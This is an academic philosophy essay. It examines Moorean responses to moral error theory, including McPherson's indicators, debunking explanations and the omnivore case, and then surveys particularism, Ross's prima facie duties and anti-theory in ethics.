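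People who never treated their own confidence as a sign of good evidence could hardly form beliefs, and those who do trust themselves need a special reason to trust other people less. A claim that conflicts with many beliefs on many subjects probably conflicts with a lot of evidence. To explain debunking, McPherson imagines someone who answers an error theorist about beauty by saying "But I am very beautiful." This is a poor premise, because people tend to overestimate their own desirable qualities. "Some sunsets are beautiful" doesn't have that problem. A debunking explanation can count without being proved, but it needs some support. The hypothesis that an evil demon deceives everyone about their hands doesn't count, because nobody has any specific evidence for it.

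The table gives McPherson's assessment of the two arguments.

| | "I have hands", against scepticism | "Torturing children for fun is wrong", against error theory |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Extremely high | Very high |
| Non-philosophers | Almost none doubt the external world | Almost all accept the premise, but some also accept error theory |
| Extent of revision | Nearly all beliefs about the world | Moral beliefs, and beliefs about morality |
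| Standard ways of knowing | Scepticism conflicts with most of them | Error theory conflicts with none of them |
| Debunking explanations | No credible ones | Many credible ones |

Some of the moral scores need defending. As McPherson says, every ethics teacher has met students who regard error theory as clear-eyed realism. Moral questions are also generally so controversial that the agreement about torture might be an accident. One objection is that error theory would change more than he allows, because moral beliefs affect so much of what people do. McPherson replies that people could still have non-moral reasons for acting. Scepticism about the external world would also remove most moral knowledge, since nobody can know that a particular crime was wrong without knowing that it happened.

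He considers debunking the most serious problem. Mackie argued that people disagree about morality because their judgments reflect their ways of life, and he could say that they agree about torture because all ways of life overlap. Emotions such as disgust influence moral judgments. People also adjust their values to suit their position, like the union leader whose views change when he joins management. Gilbert Harman suggested that rich and poor tacitly agreed to a strict rule against harming others and a weaker duty to help them, because everyone gains from a ban on harm while a strong duty to help would burden the rich.

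McPherson claims only that each of these explanations is a credible hypothesis. But they don't all apply to his own example. Harman's bargain might explain why people think that failing to help is less bad than harming, and promotion might explain a manager's views on strikes. It is hard to see whose interests, or which bargain, would explain the belief that torturing children for fun is wrong. Good debunking explanations of some moral beliefs don't by themselves make others vulnerable, so the list makes this premise look weaker than it is.

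### The brick and the table

McPherson also needs to show that the indicators can identify bad Moorean arguments. His clearest example is a person who hears for the first time that, according to physics, a brick is mostly empty space. The person raps on the brick, finds it perfectly solid, and concludes that the physicists are wrong. Confidence and popular opinion might both have supported him at the time. But accepting the physics would only require him to change his beliefs about solidity, and the physics rests on experimental science, which is one of the standard ways of knowing. There is also a good debunking explanation of his premise, which is that he has confused being solid with having no visible holes.

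McPherson thinks that before anyone had evidence for atoms, pointing out that a brick is solid might have been a good reply to flimsy speculative metaphysics. So whether a claim is a Moorean fact depends on whether it is more credible than the particular argument against it, and a better argument can change that.

McPherson's other comparison is with the metaphysicians who deny that there are tables. They believe only in simples, which are objects without parts, and say that where people think there is a table there are just simples arranged in the shape of one. Accepting this would change a huge number of beliefs, but all in the same way, and it would leave science and perception much as they were. There is also a debunking explanation of why people reject this view. They are sure that there is a table in the room rather than a disguised Martian or nothing, and they may mistake this for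 certainty that the simples make up a further object. McPherson finds it unsatisfactory to answer these metaphysicians by pointing at a table. Since the moral argument is similar in these respects, he concludes that its prospects are poor too.

This is the weakest step in McPherson's case. Kelly thinks pointing at tables *is* a good answer, as his reply to the charge of dogmatism shows, and McPherson concedes that if Kelly's side is right about tables, the indicators would support a more optimistic view of the moral argument. The indicators have no fixed weights or passing threshold, so whether a middling score is good enough depends on which comparison seems most apt. The brick is a less controversial example of failure, but it differs importantly from the moral case because error theorists have no evidence about wrongness comparable to physicists' strong experimental evidence about bricks.

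### Reflective equilibrium as a defence

Michael Huemer defends the Moorean response to error theory in a different way. He thinks reflective equilibrium is very unlikely to lead anyone to error theory, because accepting it would mean rejecting all their moral beliefs.

McPherson replies that people can understand the method in two ways, neither of which helps. On the first, people should accept whatever they *would* believe after hearing all the relevant arguments. But people can react badly to good arguments. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that the gambler's fallacy could survive this process, since some people might hear every argument against it and still find it convincing. On the second, people should accept whatever they *ought* to believe after hearing the arguments. This is better advice, but it amounts to little more than following their evidence, and it doesn't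 settle whether the evidence supports error theory.

He illustrates the point with a believer in astrology who is so confident that no new information would change his mind, and who could not give up astrology without rejecting his whole body of astrological beliefs. Huemer's defence seems to cover this believer too. The example works against a defence that depends only on how firmly and how widely people hold a set of beliefs. But astrologers make predictions that fail, so a Moorean can say what is wrong with astrology and still claim that firm beliefs deserve some weight. The Moorean will want to know what the comparable failure is in the moral case.

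### Are moral truths as secure as hands?

Fuqua argues that some moral claims are Moorean. His main example is that genocide for recreation is wrong, and he finds five ways in which it resembles the claim that people have hands. Both claims have the highest initial plausibility. Nobody needs expert training to know them. People normally believe them without inferring them from anything else. Nearly everyone who considers them accepts them, and they are so obvious that people take them for granted and rarely say them aloud.

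These similarities are real, though the belief that the earth stands still once had most of these features too. Fuqua can allow for this, because he claims only that Moorean beliefs are immune to philosophical arguments, and astronomers refuted that belief with observations. He adds that evidence of a fault in the mental capacities that produce moral beliefs might also undermine those beliefs. So his comparison supports starting with strong confidence in moral truths, but it doesn't by itself answer the debunking explanations.

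He also replies to McPherson directly:

- On popular support, he says that almost everyone who isn't a nihilist or a psychopath agrees about recreational genocide. McPherson had already granted this kind of agreement, and was pointing out that error theory has some popular support too.
- On the extent of revision, Fuqua argues that people punish, reward, blame and praise on the basis of their moral beliefs, so a world without moral knowledge would be very different. This seems right, but it would still be a smaller change than losing the external world.
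- On standard ways of knowing, he argues that nobody rejects morality without a reason, and the reason may prove too much. Several philosophers think that if evolution gives us grounds to distrust moral beliefs, it also gives us grounds to distrust mathematics, science or philosophy itself.
- On debunking, he asks why a belief should lose any standing because of arguments that fail. Sceptics have produced clever arguments against every kind of knowledge, and nobody thinks less of the belief in hands on that account.

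The disagreement about debunking is about what a person should do before she knows whether a debunking explanation succeeds. McPherson is right that she should lower her confidence, and Fuqua is right that this may not be enough to help the error theorist. Suppose her credence in the torture premise would be 0.99 if every debunking explanation failed and 0.5 if one succeeded, and she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that one does. Her credence should then be about 0.89. If the error theorist's two claims are independent and equally credible, each would need a credence above roughly 0.94 for their conjunction to be more credible than the premise. If she thought a debunking explanation was almost certain to succeed, her credence in the premise would be close to 0.5, and far less credible claims could defeat it.

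Sampson's Moorean premise in *Moorean Arguments Against the Error Theory* is that it is wrong to burn someone alive for the reading light it provides. Olson, an error theorist, argues against it by claiming that moral facts would require a relation in which some facts simply favour certain actions, independently of anyone's goals or any institution's rules, and that this relation is too "queer" to exist. Olson says he can offer no argument for its queerness, which he calls "metaphysical bedrock". Many philosophers don't find the relation strange, and many others deny that moral talk implies it. Sampson thinks neither of Olson's claims is nearly as plausible as the premise about burning people.

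To make up the difference, Olson suggests a debunking explanation in which natural selection favoured people who returned favours, kept agreements and looked after their children, and moral beliefs arose because they helped to enforce such behaviour. Sampson classifies this as *higher-order evidence*, evidence about how well people have assessed their other evidence. He welcomes it but thinks that error theorists should then consider all the higher-order evidence, including disagreement. Almost everyone accepts the Moorean premise, while philosophers are at best evenly split on each of the error theorist's claims. They are also divided over whether evolutionary debunking works. If a believer in moral facts may assume that, say, survival is good or pain is bad, she can explain how evolution could have given people roughly accurate moral beliefs, which they could then improve by reflection,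 but philosophers dispute whether she may assume this.

Sampson's appeal to consensus provides less support than it seems to. If evolution gave everyone the same moral beliefs, as Olson suggests, then everyone would agree whether or not the beliefs were true. The number of believers adds little if their beliefs have a single source, just as a thousand stories add little if a villager hears them all from one unreliable traveller. The disagreement among philosophers about Olson's premises doesn't have this problem, and it is the stronger part of Sampson's case.

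Sampson has good replies to two other debunking explanations. Streumer argues that nobody can believe an error theory about *all* reasons, because a believer would have to think there was no reason to believe it. He thinks this is why rival claims seem more plausible. Sampson answers that this inability would explain why people don't accept the theory, but not why they are so sure that burning people is wrong, since they could have suspended judgment. Other critics suggest that people cling to morality because losing it would be upsetting. But some people would be relieved to learn that they have no obligations, and some philosophers enjoy debunking what others cherish. This explanation therefore helps error theorists only if they can show that comfort affects one side more than the other.

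Christopher Cowie argues that error theory isn't much less plausible than its rivals, because recent work on moral paradoxes shows that the rivals also have consequences that ordinary people find incredible. Kahn (2025) objects in *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory* that a paradox may force people to give up one of several attractive moral claims, but error theory implies that every claim about what is wrong is false, including those that no paradox involves.

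### The argument from reasons for belief

Debunking explanations would matter less if error theory conflicted with something even more secure than morality. Cosker-Rowland, in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons*, argues that it does:

1. If error theory is true, no reasons hold regardless of what people want.
2. Reasons for belief hold regardless of what people want.
3. Anyone who knows something has a justification for believing it, and therefore a reason to believe it.
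4. So if error theory is true, nobody knows anything.
5. But someone who is thinking can know that there is thought.
6. So error theory is false.

Dinosaur bones are a reason to believe that there were dinosaurs, even for people who would prefer not to believe it. On McPherson's indicators, the claim that a thinker knows there is thought does even better than the claim about hands. Hardly anyone denies it, and giving up all knowledge would affect every subject, including science. It is also hard to imagine a debunking explanation of the belief that there is thought. A person might be wrong about having hands if a machine were producing her experiences, but she can't be wrong in believing that there is thought, because believing it is already thinking.

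An error theorist can accept all this and still reject the argument by denying that reasons for belief are the kind of reason that error theory rules out. Chris Heathwood has suggested that a reason to believe something is just a fact that makes it more probable, which involves nothing mysterious. Cosker-Rowland replies that being in the office today makes it slightly more probable that a healthy person will die there today, but she has no reason to believe that she will. This objection works against a simple definition, though a better one might avoid it. Cosker-Rowland also argues that the standard objections to defining moral reasons in non-moral terms apply just as well to reasons for belief, so error theorists must explain the difference. Olson and Streumer instead accept that there are no reasons for belief.

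*No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, a reply to arguments of this type, concludes that they will do little to persuade people who already deny that any reasons hold regardless of desires. This seems right. Such arguments also have a weakness for a Moorean, because they start from something nearly certain but then rely on a link between knowledge and morality. That link is a disputed philosophical claim, and the conclusion can be no better supported than the link allows.

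### Arguments that explain the mistake

Scarfone, in *Using and Abusing Moorean Arguments*, accepts that people start out justified in believing that some things are wrong, but denies that they can use this belief to answer an error theorist. Scarfone bases this on a distinction between *presumptive* support, which a claim has if it appears true and nobody has yet given grounds for doubt, and *dialogical* support, which a claim has if it remains justified despite the arguments people have actually made against it.

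Scarfone compares the debate over error theory to a criminal trial. The court presumes that the defendant is innocent, so at the start his lawyer needs no evidence of innocence. But once the prosecution has produced strong evidence of guilt, the lawyer can't just remind the jury of the presumption. Similarly, Scarfone argues, a Moorean who has heard the case for error theory can't go on relying on the appearance that some things are wrong, because the error theorist has challenged that appearance.

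If this were the whole argument, it would also rule out Moorean replies to Zeno, the ancient philosopher who argued that nothing moves. Most people cannot say what is wrong with Zeno's arguments, yet they reasonably go on believing in motion. Scarfone answers that Zeno never explained why things seem to move if they don't. Error theorists do explain why there seem to be moral facts. Mackie, for instance, thought that people project their feelings onto the world, much as someone disgusted by an insect comes to think of disgustingness as a property of the insect. On this view, Moorean arguments do especially badly against opponents who can explain why people make the mistake.

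The distinction helps identify what Olson's debunking explanation adds to his argument from queerness. But Scarfone asks too much of the Moorean. On his definition, a claim has dialogical support only if there is no reason to suspect that a revisionary alternative is true. He explains that he means no "rationally compelling" alternative, which leaves open how compelling it has to be. A defence lawyer doesn't need new evidence of innocence if she can show that the prosecution's case is weak. Sampson tries to do the same for the Moorean by arguing that the premises of error theory and the debunking explanations are both doubtful. If he succeeds, the Moorean has the support that Scarfone says is missing. The mere existence of a debunking explanation isn't decisive either, just as a prosecutor who describes how the defendant *could* have committed the crime hasn't yet shown that he did.

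### Defending one practice

Error theory concerns all of morality, but most arguments in ethics have narrower conclusions, and people can answer those in Moore's way too. In *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?*, McPherson (2014) considers a meat eater who knows of two well-known arguments against eating meat.

Tom Regan argued that rights can't depend on sophisticated reasoning, since young children have rights. He argued that they can't depend on being human either, since an alien who thought and loved as humans do would also have them. He concluded that being the experiencing subject of a life is enough, and that many of the animals people eat therefore have rights as strong as ours. James Rachels relied on less theory. He held that it is wrong to cause suffering and death without a strong reason, and that modern farming causes an enormous amount of both. He held that people's reasons for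 raising animals for meat are not strong enough, and that buying what farmers produce this way is also wrong.

Without looking for a flaw in either argument, the omnivore replies that it obviously isn't wrong to drink a glass of milk, and that this is more credible than all of Regan's or Rachels's premises together. McPherson thinks it must be clearly more credible for her reply to work. Suppose one friend remembers that a kitchen was yellow and another that it was beige, and the first has a slightly better memory. Someone who had to bet should bet on yellow, but shouldn't yet believe that the kitchen was yellow. Likewise, if the evidence that drinking milk isn't wrong were only slightly better than the evidence for Rachels's premises, the omnivore should suspend judgment.

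She does fairly well on confidence and popular support, though few people are as sure about steak as they are about their hands, and a small but significant number of people without philosophical training are vegetarians. She does badly on the other indicators. Becoming a vegetarian would leave almost all her non-moral beliefs and many of her moral ones unchanged, and it wouldn't conflict with any standard way of knowing. Her premise is also open to a debunking explanation that McPherson calls *status quo rationalization*, in which people tend to adopt the beliefs they need in order to approve of what they and their community already do, as slave-owning families did. Most people eat animal products every day, enjoy them, and share them with people they love, so they would find it very uncomfortable to think that they and their loved ones were doing something seriously wrong.

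François Jaquet offers a similar explanation of the belief that human interests matter much more than the comparable interests of animals. Most meat-eaters think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, yet routinely act in ways that cause great unnecessary suffering. In *A debunking argument against speciesism*, Jaquet argues that the belief is largely a way of reducing the discomfort this conflict causes. In *Against Moorean Defences of Speciesism* (2023), he describes how some defenders of the belief turned to Moorean arguments after others had repeatedly failed to find a difference between humans and animals that would justify it.

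Self-interest and custom weaken a premise because they would lead people to accept it whether or not it was true. They also weaken the support it gets from popular agreement. If eating meat makes people think that eating meat is permissible, a million meat-eaters who agree provide little more evidence than one. This doesn't show that the belief is false, and a person can have a good reason for a belief that also suits her. But she then needs to be able to give that reason, and the Moorean omnivore hoped to rely on the belief without giving one.

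The omnivore is also in a different position from someone who answers an error theorist. Olson's premises are about metaphysics, but Rachels starts from the claim that causing suffering requires a strong reason. Most omnivores already believe this and would apply it to anyone who tortured a dog, so common sense supports both sides. Even if the two sides had roughly equal support, the omnivore might have to change her behaviour. McPherson is inclined to accept a precautionary principle that people have reason to avoid acts they have strong, though not decisive, reasons to think wrong.

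### Telling good uses from bad ones

McPherson's indicators need some adjustment to serve as a test within ethics. Changing one's mind about a single practice never affects many beliefs and rarely conflicts with science, so anyone who defends a particular moral judgment will do badly on those two indicators, however good the judgment is. The sheriff's critics would do as badly as the omnivore, since people could accept that he should hang the innocent man without giving up perception or induction. The test therefore has to rely mostly on the other indicators and on a closer look at the opposing argument.

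Someone who wants to use a moral belief as a Moorean premise should therefore ask whether she would still hold it if it went against her interests, and whether people who gain nothing from it agree. She should also ask whether a debunking explanation applies to this belief in particular, not only to moral beliefs in general, and whether the argument against it depends on disputed philosophical claims or on moral judgments she is just as sure of.

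The belief that torturing children for fun is wrong does well on all these questions, and the belief that it is fine to eat meat does badly on most of them. The verdict that the sheriff must not hang the prisoner falls between them, closer to the first. It doesn't justify anyone's habits, it forbids what would be convenient for the sheriff and the town, and people with no stake in the case share it. But the opposing principle gets much of its appeal from another moral judgment that is hard to give up, that it is better if fewer people die. A utilitarian who wants to debunk the verdict has to explain it, perhaps by appealing to emotion, without discrediting that judgment as well.

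## Particularism and the case against moral theory

People who are sure that the sheriff must not hang the prisoner usually reject premise 1, that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, and look for a better principle to replace it. Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy think no replacement is needed. Particularism is a view about how moral reasons work, so even if it is true, people could still be bad at judging those reasons. It therefore doesn't show that no principle could ever give someone a good reason to change a verdict, or that Moorean responses in ethics would nearly always succeed.

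### Holism about reasons

Dancy's main argument starts from *holism about reasons*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he explains this as the view that a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it.

Suppose that Nora is selling her car and tells the buyer it has never been in an accident, although it has. The fact that this is a lie counts against saying it. That evening, in a card game that allows bluffing, she tells the other players she has an ace when she doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that in a game like this, the fact that a statement is a lie may count *in favour* of making it, because bluffing makes the game more exciting.

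Philosophers who reject holism are called *atomists*. They think a reason always counts in the same direction, so the lie still counts against Nora's bluff, but the players' enjoyment outweighs it. A reason that is outweighed can still leave an obligation behind. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to help the victims of a car crash has done the right thing, but she still owes her friend an explanation, because the promise still counted for something. Nora owes the other players nothing, which favours the holist. An atomist could reply that a bluff isn't really a lie, since nobody at the table expects the truth.

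Dancy's clearest example is about belief. If something looks red to a person, she normally has a reason to believe it is red. But suppose she knows a drug has swapped red and blue in her vision. The same appearance is now a reason to believe the thing is blue. It no longer supports red at all, so it isn't just weak evidence for red that stronger evidence outweighs. Dancy thinks reasons for action can change in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but can count in favour of it when the act is a protest against a law that should not exist.

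Holists have to separate reasons from the conditions under which they count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The fact that the remark is funny may be a reason to make it. A receptive audience *enables* the humour to be a reason but is not itself a reason to make the remark. If the remark is also offensive, this may *disable* the reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all. A gloomy mood may *intensify* the reason, because a joke would then do more good.

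Some critics reject this distinction. They say that Nora's full reason not to lie to the buyer includes the fact that he expects the truth, and that this fuller reason always counts against lying. Väyrynen points out in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* (2023) that examples alone can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the reason in each example is. They can still agree on every verdict, including that Nora may bluff but must not deceive the buyer. So people can be confident in a verdict but much less confident about which features of the case support it.

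### From holism to doing without principles

Dancy distinguishes two kinds of principle. An *absolute* principle, such as premise 1, determines whether an act is right or wrong overall. A *contributory* principle identifies a feature that always counts for or against an act, though other features can outweigh it.

Dancy argues that a set of absolute principles can't explain moral conflict. Suppose one principle forbids every lie and another requires every act that would save a life. If a lie would save a life, one of the principles must be false, so there were never real reasons on both sides. A theory with only one absolute principle avoids this problem, but he thinks any such theory is false because more than one kind of thing matters morally.

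Holism is his argument against contributory principles. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, notes that Dancy once claimed that holism makes moral principles impossible, and later called this rash. Dancy's more careful argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasons for belief and ordinary reasons for action can change direction from case to case.
2. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, so it would be strange if moral reasons worked in a completely different way.
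3. So moral reasons can probably change direction too.
4. People can think rationally about what to believe without a stock of features that always count in the same direction.
5. So they can think rationally about morality without one.

This argument allows some principles to be true. Finding a few features that always count against an act wouldn't refute Dancy, since he claims only that moral thought doesn't depend on having enough principles. But the argument rests on an analogy, and Dancy still has to explain how people learn from experience if they don't learn principles.

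Dancy compares moral experience to knowing how to use the word "and". A competent speaker can use it in "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and many other ways without having a single core meaning in mind. Similarly, he thinks, an experienced person knows the range of differences that cruelty or a promise can make. If a feature mattered in an earlier case, she has reason to check whether it matters in a new one, but she can't conclude that it must.

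Väyrynen worries that particularism gives too little guidance. If a feature may count for an act, against it or not at all, then someone who knows that it mattered before can infer little about a new case.

Dancy's notion of a *default* reason might help. On this view, pain is bad by default, so we need no further explanation when it is bad, but we do when it isn't. Shoelace colour has no such default. Wearing red laces might be wrong if they signal to an accomplice in a crime, but then the signal explains why the colour matters. If the prisoner's innocence is a default reason in the sheriff's case, anyone who thinks it doesn't count has to say what has disabled it. The mob's threat doesn't seem to do this. It gives the sheriff an opposing reason, which still has to be weighed against the prisoner's innocence.

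The more particularists rely on defaults, though, the more defaults resemble principles. Schroeder suggests that some features might be defaults in every context and all other reasons might come from them. He cites Jeff Horty, who used formal logic to model how defaults produce reasons, and how other considerations defeat, strengthen or weaken them. Horty's model includes all of Dancy's distinctions but still relies on general rules.

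### Ross on promises

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of contributory principles in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), where he called them principles of *prima facie duty*. A prima facie duty is a consideration that always counts in favour of an act and would make it a person's actual duty if nothing else were morally relevant. His list includes keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, helping others and not harming them. If someone has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident instead, both considerations count, but she should prevent the accident.

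Ross thought the general principles of prima facie duty were more secure than judgments about what someone ought to do overall, even though he left the overall decision to judgment. He held that the principles are self-evident to a mature person who thinks about them carefully, just as mathematical axioms are. He considered overall judgments only "more or less probable opinions", partly because nearly every act eventually affects many people in ways nobody can foresee, and partly because there is no principle for weighing one duty against another.

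Even so, Ross thought that people come to know these principles through cases. A child sees that two matches and two more make four, sees the same with balls on a wire, and eventually grasps that two and two must make four. People likewise first see that one promise counts in favour of an act, and later that any promise does. So Ross trusted some particular judgments completely, such as the judgment that *this* promise counts for something. He was much less sure that the person ought to keep it, all things considered.

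This position is coherent. Nobody can coherently be surer of a principle than of a verdict it entails, but a contributory principle doesn't entail any verdict about what to do overall. Someone could have a credence of 0.99 that promises always count and only 0.7 that she should keep this one. For the same reason, the verdict that she should break it is no evidence against the principle. The sheriff's case counts against premise 1 because that premise is absolute.

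Ross himself was arguing against a view very close to premise 1. Its leading defender was Moore, who held that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise, but Ross thinks people plainly don't believe this on reflection.

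Utilitarians reply that keeping promises also strengthens public confidence in them, and that breaking promises weakens it. If these effects are worth x and y units, keeping the promise produces 1,000 + x units of good and breaking it produces 1,001 − y, so keeping it may produce more good. Ross answers by changing the example so that breaking the promise would directly produce 1,000 + x + y + z units, where z is tiny. After subtracting y for the lost confidence, the total is 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping the promise would produce. The utilitarian has to say that the promise should be broken for the sake of z.

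Ross is convinced that a promise as such always counts in favour of keeping it. He says he has genuinely tried to give up this conviction in response to the claim that it is self-evident that only the amount of good matters, but can't. He thinks it absurd to abandon what he knows "at the bidding of a theory". This is a Moorean response to Moore's own ethical theory, but Ross is a generalist, and the conviction he holds fixed is itself a principle.

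Particular cases can count against that principle too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes several that W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, a defender of Moore's view, raised in 1932. In one, a rich miser pretends to be poor and gets another man to promise him $100 in six months. The man then discovers the fraud, and it seems that he has no reason at all to pay. Ross replied that the promise is void because the miser broke an implied agreement between the two men to tell each other the truth. But people don't always have to tell each other the whole truth when they make agreements. A utilitarian can explain more easily why this agreement excluded pretending to be poor, since honouring fraudulent promises generally does harm.

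A particularist would say that the fraud disables the reason, so this promise doesn't count. Ross could accept this and keep his argument against Moore, because it needs only the claim that *some* promises bind people regardless of how much good keeping them does. This weaker claim is more credible, since it doesn't depend on explaining away the miser. A Moorean response is better if it holds fixed the weakest claim that defeats the argument.

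Ross thought people could reject even a strong conviction if it conflicted with others that stand up better to reflection. He also suggested that some of the strongest feelings of moral disgust might be relics of forgotten taboos, which is an early example of a debunking explanation.

### Principles that allow for exceptions

In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but deny that it supports particularism. For example, one could hold the principle that if an act would give someone pleasure, that is a reason to do it, unless the pleasure is sadistic. This principle has no exceptions beyond the one it states, yet holism is still true of pleasure, which counts in favour of some acts and not of others. As Schroeder explains, a generalist needs only a way to divide the possible cases into those where a feature counts for an act, those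 where it counts against it and those where it doesn't count. That division can be perfectly general, and it might even be simple.

Dancy has two replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and his later work. In the encyclopedia, he imagines a generalist who defends the principle that promises always count. She handles counterexamples by adding conditions, such as that the promised act is not immoral and that no one extracted the promise by threats. Dancy objects that the result is no longer a reason. People keep a promise because they made it, and the absence of threats only allows the promise to count. He asks why every reason should need such a long guarantee before it can be a reason. This is a good reply to atomists, who try to include all the conditions in the reason, but it is less effective against McKeever and Ridge, whose principles can list the conditions separately.

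He also replies that even if some set of principles happened to fit all the facts about reasons, this would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just *is* being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that a principle about non-malicious pleasure holds everywhere.

Schroeder thinks Dancy's real target is a narrower idea, that nothing could be a reason unless some features are reasons in themselves, whatever the circumstances. Many moral philosophers have believed this, and holism is a serious challenge to it. But someone can reject the idea and still have a completely general theory. For example, some religious believers hold that every wrong act is wrong because God forbids it. This single principle explains every wrong without treating any act as wrong in itself.

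McKeever and Ridge also have a positive argument for principles. A wise person can work out what is right in new circumstances if she has all the relevant information. Given holism, she has to consider both the reasons and whatever might disable them. If the possible reasons and disablers were unlimited, she could never finish checking them, so there must be a limited number, and principles could list them all. Schroeder doubts this because the same reasoning seems to fail for evidence. Almost anything can be evidence for something or undermine that evidence, yet people know a great deal. The argument also seems to imply that people must rule out every way they could be wrong before they know anything. Moore rejected the same requirement when sceptics imposed it on his belief about the pencil.

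### Does learning require a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that people couldn't use moral words at all unless there were patterns to learn. In their example, someone hears that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. She learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and now judges it right. Then she learns that many more people died as a result, and goes back to her first judgment. Her verdict depends on the non-moral facts, and other people can follow each change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in detail, and its main steps are these:

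1. There can be no moral difference without a non-moral difference, so two worlds that are alike in every non-moral way are also alike morally.
2. It follows that some enormous general statement is true, listing every possible combination of non-moral facts that makes an act right.
3. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new ones.
4. They could do this only if the combinations on the list have something in common that people can pick up.
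5. A statement of what they have in common would be a moral principle.

Particularists usually accept the first two steps. They point out that the enormous statement isn't a principle, because it includes countless irrelevant facts and explains nothing. Dancy rejects step 4. Psychologists have suggested that people learn some concepts from typical examples, or *prototypes*. Most birds fly, but penguins don't, and people still recognise penguins as birds because they have enough of the other typical features. Dancy thinks people could learn "right" in the same way, without right acts having any one thing in common. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu also concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling reason to think right acts share a pattern.

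The bird example gives Dancy only limited support. Biologists can say what birds have in common, even if children learn the word without knowing it, so learning a word from prototypes doesn't show that the things it applies to have nothing else in common. Being similar enough to a set of prototypes is also a kind of pattern, though perhaps one that nobody could put into words. But a methodist wants principles in order to correct verdicts, and a pattern that nobody can state would be no use for that.

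Step 3 also assumes that people apply "right" correctly. If they merely agree about new cases, their *judgments* must have a pattern, but right acts might not share it. People who all grew up with the same prejudice would also agree about new cases.

### Hedged principles

Väyrynen thinks a principle can explain something even if it is impossible to list all its exceptions in advance. "Breaking promises is wrong, except when it isn't" is uninformative, but a useful *hedged* principle comes with an account of why the relevant feature matters, and the same account explains the exceptions. For example, inequality might be bad when and because it is unfair or fails to benefit everyone. If so, it may not be bad when some people are worse off through their own choices, or when it makes everyone better off than they would otherwise be.

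The miser case shows what this could add to Ross's principle. On one possible account, promises matter because people are entitled to rely on assurances that others freely give them. Someone who obtains an assurance by fraud has no such entitlement, so the account explains both why promises usually count and why this one doesn't.

Hedged principles also complicate Moorean responses. A verdict and an exceptionless principle that conflict can't both be true, but when a verdict conflicts with a hedged principle, the case may just be an exception. A person could abuse this by declaring an exception whenever a principle became inconvenient. To guard against that, she should ask whether her account of the principle would have led her to expect the exception before she knew the case. An omnivore who accepts that causing suffering needs a strong reason, but makes an exception for farm animals, would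 have to explain why suffering matters in a way that excludes theirs.

Garrett Cullity takes a position between the two camps. He thinks some considerations count for an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. Someone who agrees with him can't argue from holism about *all* reasons, and has to examine the considerations one at a time. Roger Crisp has suggested that virtues such as honesty are among the constant ones. Dancy disagrees, because wiping a torturer's brow while he works would be considerate, but its being considerate seems to be no reason to do it.

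### The case against moral theory

*Anti-theorists* think that systematic moral theory is unnecessary, undesirable or impossible. Stanley Clarke and Evan Simpson collected essays by several of them in *Anti-Theory in Ethics and Moral Conservatism* (1989). One of the best known, Annette Baier, criticised philosophers for modelling morality on a system of laws. She thought that much of moral life depends on trust, including the trust between parents and young children, and that philosophers had neglected it because they focused on obligations between equals.

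Bernard Williams was the most influential anti-theorist. He accepted that people's values conflict, but thought people could resolve the conflicts rationally without a theory, by using their judgment in each case. He also thought that theory could damage personal life. In a famous example, a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. If he saves her both because she is his wife and because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, Williams says he has had "one thought too many".

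Cueni and Queloz, in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, ask why people want explicit and consistent principles. Their answer begins with politics. People who live together need a way to settle their conflicts that they can see as more than brute force. In a small community, they may accept a decision because they know and trust the person who made it. In a large modern society, they can't know everyone who has power over them, so they need another way to check that decisions are reasonable and impartial. Officials can provide one by stating their reasons and applying them consistently.

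How much system this requires depends on who has to justify a decision, which cases they have to cover and whom they have to convince. Cueni and Queloz think that in practice officials need much less than a complete ethical theory, because they have to decide only the cases that actually arise, consistently with earlier ones, in terms that make sense to members of their own community. Something like a complete theory would be needed if everyone had to decide every conceivable case in terms that anyone could accept. Even the US Supreme Court doesn't need a full theory, since it decides only the cases that reach it, tries to settle no more future cases than necessary, and answers to the citizens of one country.

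The sheriff is an official, so this weaker demand applies to him. He owes the town a reason for what he does with his prisoner, and "I know that he is innocent" is one he can state publicly and apply again. The argument for hanging the prisoner works only if the sheriff hides his real reason, since people who learned of it would stop trusting the courts. So the town has good reason to want a firm rule against punishing people whom officials know to be innocent. This doesn't show that the rule is true in every possible case, and utilitarians have often defended such rules by pointing to their good effects.

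Martha Nussbaum argues that private life needs theory too. She thinks that ordinary people already follow crude theories, that only good theories can drive out bad ones, and that people also need something to correct their selfish desires and a way to turn moral ideas into laws. Cueni and Queloz agree that these needs are real but think that careful reflection can meet them without a full theory. In their view, someone can see that a commitment to avoiding unnecessary suffering conflicts with industrial meat production just by thinking both through. So an omnivore who rejects moral theory can still face a serious challenge from two of her own convictions.

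Cueni and Queloz also accept Williams's point that theory has a drawback. He thought that a worthwhile life includes people who "feel more than they can say", and that they would lose something if they had to justify every feeling in public terms. Cueni and Queloz say that how much of this loss to accept is a question about how to live that no theory can answer for everyone.

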